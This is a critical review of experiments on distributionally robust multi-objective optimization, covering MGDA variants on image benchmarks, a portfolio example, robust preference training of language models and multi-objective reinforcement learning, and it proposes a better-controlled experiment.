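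Office-31 has pictures of 31 kinds of object from three sources, each treated as a separate task: Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam. Every method was least accurate on Amazon, where Double-Clip MGDA reached 79.06%, MoCo 78.84% and plain MGDA 78.17%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 449 Amazon images, which would mean that Double-Clip MGDA classified one more image correctly than MoCo. By the same calculation, the three sources would have 696 test images in total, of which Double-Clip MGDA classified 598 correctly and plain MGDA 592.

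Yang and colleagues report no error bars for the image results. They repeated only two regression experiments, with 100 random seeds each, and measured the length of the weighted gradient at the end of training, which does not show how well a model performs on shifted data. On synthetic data, the length averaged 1.22 for Double-Clip MGDA and 2.53 for the double-loop method. On white-wine data, the averages were 0.175 and 0.240, respectively.

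### Larger steps, higher accuracy

The accuracy rankings closely follow the step sizes. On both Multi-MNIST and CelebA, Double-Clip MGDA used an encoder step size of 0.005 and ranked first. MoCo and the double-loop method used 0.0005 and came next, and the other five methods used 0.0001 and came last. On Office-31, the method FAMO had the smallest step size and the lowest accuracy.

Clipping shortens some steps, so the fifty-fold difference overstates the gap. Double-Clip MGDA still moves the encoder further than plain MGDA unless the weighted gradient has a norm above 25.

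Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of every method and found that, on the regression problems, methods without clipping work in a different range of step sizes. Clipping may therefore have the advantage of making large steps safe. But all the methods trained for the same number of passes through the data, so those with small steps may not have finished training. The three best methods on Multi-MNIST ranked in the same order with and without an attack, which also suggests that they were better trained in general. Training the slower methods for longer would help show whether undertraining explains their worse results.

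On Office-31, plain MGDA and two of its variants, MoDo and SDMGrad, had identical accuracy on all three sources, probably because they barely adjusted the task weights. For MGDA and MoDo, the step size for the weights was 0.00005, and training took 2,170 steps. Even if the weighted gradient products for two tasks differed by 1 at every step, the gap between their weights would change by only about 0.11.

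The code also departs from the theory in several places. It takes the double-loop method's three values of η from one inner run. It also trains the task classifiers with ordinary SGD at the same step size for every method, so the algorithms differ mainly in how they train the encoder. The theorem for Double-Clip MGDA sets the clipping threshold to δε, where δ is the probability of failure and ε is the target accuracy, but the Multi-MNIST and CelebA experiments use a threshold of 0.5, which implies ε > 1 for any δ below one half.

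### Do the tests match the ambiguity set?

FGSM tests a kind of shift that the robust objective does not cover, because it creates new images instead of reweighting existing ones. A Wasserstein set would match FGSM more closely. Yang and colleagues also computed the attack from the sum of the tasks' gradients, so each image gets one change meant to raise the total loss. In training, each task has its own adversary, so a matching test would need to attack each task separately and report its accuracy under its own attack.

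Protection against reweighting might still help indirectly, for example by giving difficult images more weight in training. If so, accuracy under attack should improve as λ falls and larger shifts are penalized less. Yang and colleagues tried four values of λ on the two-digit task (accuracy is again in percent).

| λ | No attack | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.03 | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
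| 0.4 | 95.54 | 80.16 | 63.13 | 58.94 | 55.78 |
| 0.6 | 95.67 | 83.50 | 65.97 | 60.39 | 57.12 |
| 1.0 | 95.99 | 83.56 | 66.17 | 61.33 | 57.97 |
| 1.6 | 96.01 | 83.57 | 65.96 | 60.77 | 57.38 |

The most pessimistic setting, λ = 0.4, did worst in every column. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small λ makes the optimization harder, which is plausible because their bound on the gradient noise grows like 1/λ² and they used the same step sizes for every λ. The table does not include ordinary training with the same optimizer, which would correspond to a λ so large that the penalized risk is just the mean loss.

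The row might have looked much like the others. If a network fits nearly all its training images, its losses on them are all close to zero, so reweighting them changes little. Robust and ordinary training then have almost the same objective.

The CelebA test is a better match, because a change in how common an attribute is can be a reweighting. However, the training procedure already corrected for the imbalance before applying the adversary. If 2% of the faces in a batch are bald, each bald face gets a weight of 25 and every other face a weight of 0.51. These weights define the nominal distribution, in which faces with and without the attribute are equally common. Balanced accuracy is accuracy under that distribution, so ordinary training with the same weights would also optimize for it.

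The three sources in Office-31 differ from one another, but each task's training and test images come from the same source, so the test involves no shift between training and use.

Separate shifts are natural only in Office-31, because it is the only one of the three data sets where each task has its own images. In Multi-MNIST and CelebA the tasks share their images, so a change in the images is a shift common to all the tasks. In CelebA, for example, a separate adversary for each task can give photographs of people in hats more weight for the eyeglasses task and less for the baldness task, although no single population of faces has both proportions.

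The results for Multi-MNIST and CelebA also combine the tasks into one number per method, so readers can't check whether one network dominates another. The Office-31 results give a separate number for each of the three sources, and Double-Clip MGDA is at least as accurate as every other method on each source.

### A portfolio without a comparison

The risks in the portfolio example of Mastrogiacomo and colleagues are convex, so the computed front does not depend on step sizes or on how far training got. One group of stocks is Enel and Volkswagen, and the other is Hewlett Packard and Intesa Sanpaolo. The returns run from December 2019 to November 2020 and include a day on which Enel's shares lost 22%.

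But Mastrogiacomo and colleagues compute the risks from the same 252 days that they use to choose the portfolios, and they do not compare the robust front with a nominal one. According to the averages they publish, only Enel in the first group and Hewlett Packard in the second had a positive average return, so every portfolio in the nominal Pareto set, which is based on average returns, holds only those two shares. Robust portfolios may also hold the other shares to spread the risk. Returns from the following year could show whether spreading the risk reduced the losses.

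(As written, the constraints also allow an investor to buy nothing. That has zero risk in both groups and would dominate any portfolio with losses on its worst days, so the plotted front presumably assumes that all the money is invested.)

### Language models with several rewards

Some work on language models compares robust with ordinary training. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. One version uses a Wasserstein set and the other uses a KL set.

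In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on labels determined by a reward that was one part anger to nine parts fear. They then scored the trained models with rewards that gave anger increasing weight. Plain DPO did best close to the training mixture but much worse further away, while both robust versions stayed stable and did better under the shift. The KL set suits this test because some training pairs already favour the angrier response, and the adversary can give those pairs more weight.

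In another experiment, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, both robust versions dominated plain DPO on the five rewards checked, scoring higher on each. Xu and colleagues had not used three of those rewards in training.

These results do not concern per-objective robustness, however, because the rewards are mixed before the worst case is taken. The KL version weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a constant. With τ = 0.01, one of the settings for an 8-billion-parameter model, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few difficult pairs determine most of the training. The robust version of that model scored higher than plain DPO on a mathematics benchmark (0.22 against 0.03) and on following instructions (0.75 against 0.62), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). It may have scored higher partly because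 it did less damage to existing abilities, but the comparison cannot test this because it leaves out the model as it was before this training.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) keeps the rewards separate and traces whole fronts, but its ambiguity set contains distributions of user preferences instead of data. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one 7-billion-parameter model that takes the desired trade-off from its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts the distribution of trade-offs towards those on which the model currently does worst. MAESTRO scores each response by something close to its rank within a batch, which keeps a reward with large numbers from dominating and largely avoids the dependence on units that a shared λ creates.

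Lee and colleagues ran a kind of controlled comparison that the image experiments lack. They compared the adversary with three fixed distributions of trade-offs and kept the rest of the training the same. The adversary gave a somewhat better front than the best fixed distribution for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a much better one for humour and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that favoured even trade-offs was the best of the three for the first pair of rewards and the worst for the second, so a developer could not have known which one to use without trying them.

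Lee and colleagues also tested a shift in how the objectives are measured. They rescored every method's responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, while the scores of one method, which writes target reward values into the prompt, dropped sharply. The test did not compare MAESTRO with a version of itself without the adversary.

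### Reinforcement learning in changing environments

In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) measured how well agents can reproduce a Pareto front when their environment varies. They tested eight algorithms in six simulated domains, including one with a hopping robot whose floor may be slippery. They trained each algorithm on randomly drawn environments, which prepares an agent for the average environment rather than the worst one.

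The measure is based on hypervolume, the volume of the region that a front dominates. In each test environment, Teoh and colleagues divided the hypervolume of the agent's front by that of the best known front, so a perfect score is 1. The best algorithm in each domain scored as follows, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Domain | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
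| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

The scores leave much room for improvement, but we can't tell from them whether worst-case training would help. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning many environments at once, since the best known fronts can come from specialists that were each trained on a single environment.

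Teoh and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent on the hopping robot's standard reward, a fixed combination of speed, effort and staying upright. They then used the same reward to score the policies on the multi-objective agents' fronts. In all six test environments, the best policies from several of the multi-objective algorithms scored far higher than the ordinary agent. The best policy on a normal floor leaned forward to go faster, while the best on a slippery floor stayed upright. Choosing the best policy for each environment requires knowing the environment, so the result supports having a set of policies to switch between more than it supports any single robust policy.

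### An experiment that would isolate the benefit

An experiment could isolate the benefit of per-objective robustness by training the same network with the same optimizer in three versions: on the ordinary losses, on the per-objective worst cases, and on the worst case of the combined loss, where one adversary reweights the images for all the tasks. Each version would need the same amount of computation and a separate search for a good step size. A grid of Chebyshev weights would trace the Pareto fronts better than MGDA, which doesn't let the experimenter set the trade-off. With 11 sets of weights and five random seeds, the three versions would take 165 training runs per data set.

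The test shifts should be ones that the ambiguity set allows, such as a larger share of night scenes. They should affect the tasks separately in one test and together in another. Per-objective training ought to help most in the first test. If it does worse than training on the combined loss in the second, the difference would measure how much performance is lost by preparing for combinations of shifts that cannot happen.

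Experiments should report every task's loss. For industrial processes, *Pareto-optimal treatment of uncertainties in model-based process design and operation* (2025) recalculates the objectives of nominally Pareto-optimal designs under different scenarios and compares the nominal Pareto set with the one for per-objective worst cases. For trained networks, the most informative figures would be how many nominally Pareto-optimal networks a robust network dominates after a distribution shift, and how much accuracy robust networks lose when there is no shift.

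A first step requiring much less computation would be to train one network with Double-Clip MGDA on the ordinary losses and compare its penalized risks with those of the robust network on held-out images. At λ = 0.6, a task's penalized risk is usually just its mean loss plus the variance of its loss divided by 2.4. For example, if the ordinary network has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.48 on some task, and the robust network has 0.22 and 0.24, their penalized risks are 0.40 and 0.32. Robust training would then have lowered the penalized risk, as intended, while raising the mean loss only slightly. If the robust network's penalized risks were no lower than the ordinary network's, robust training would have brought no benefit even on the measure it is designed to improve.
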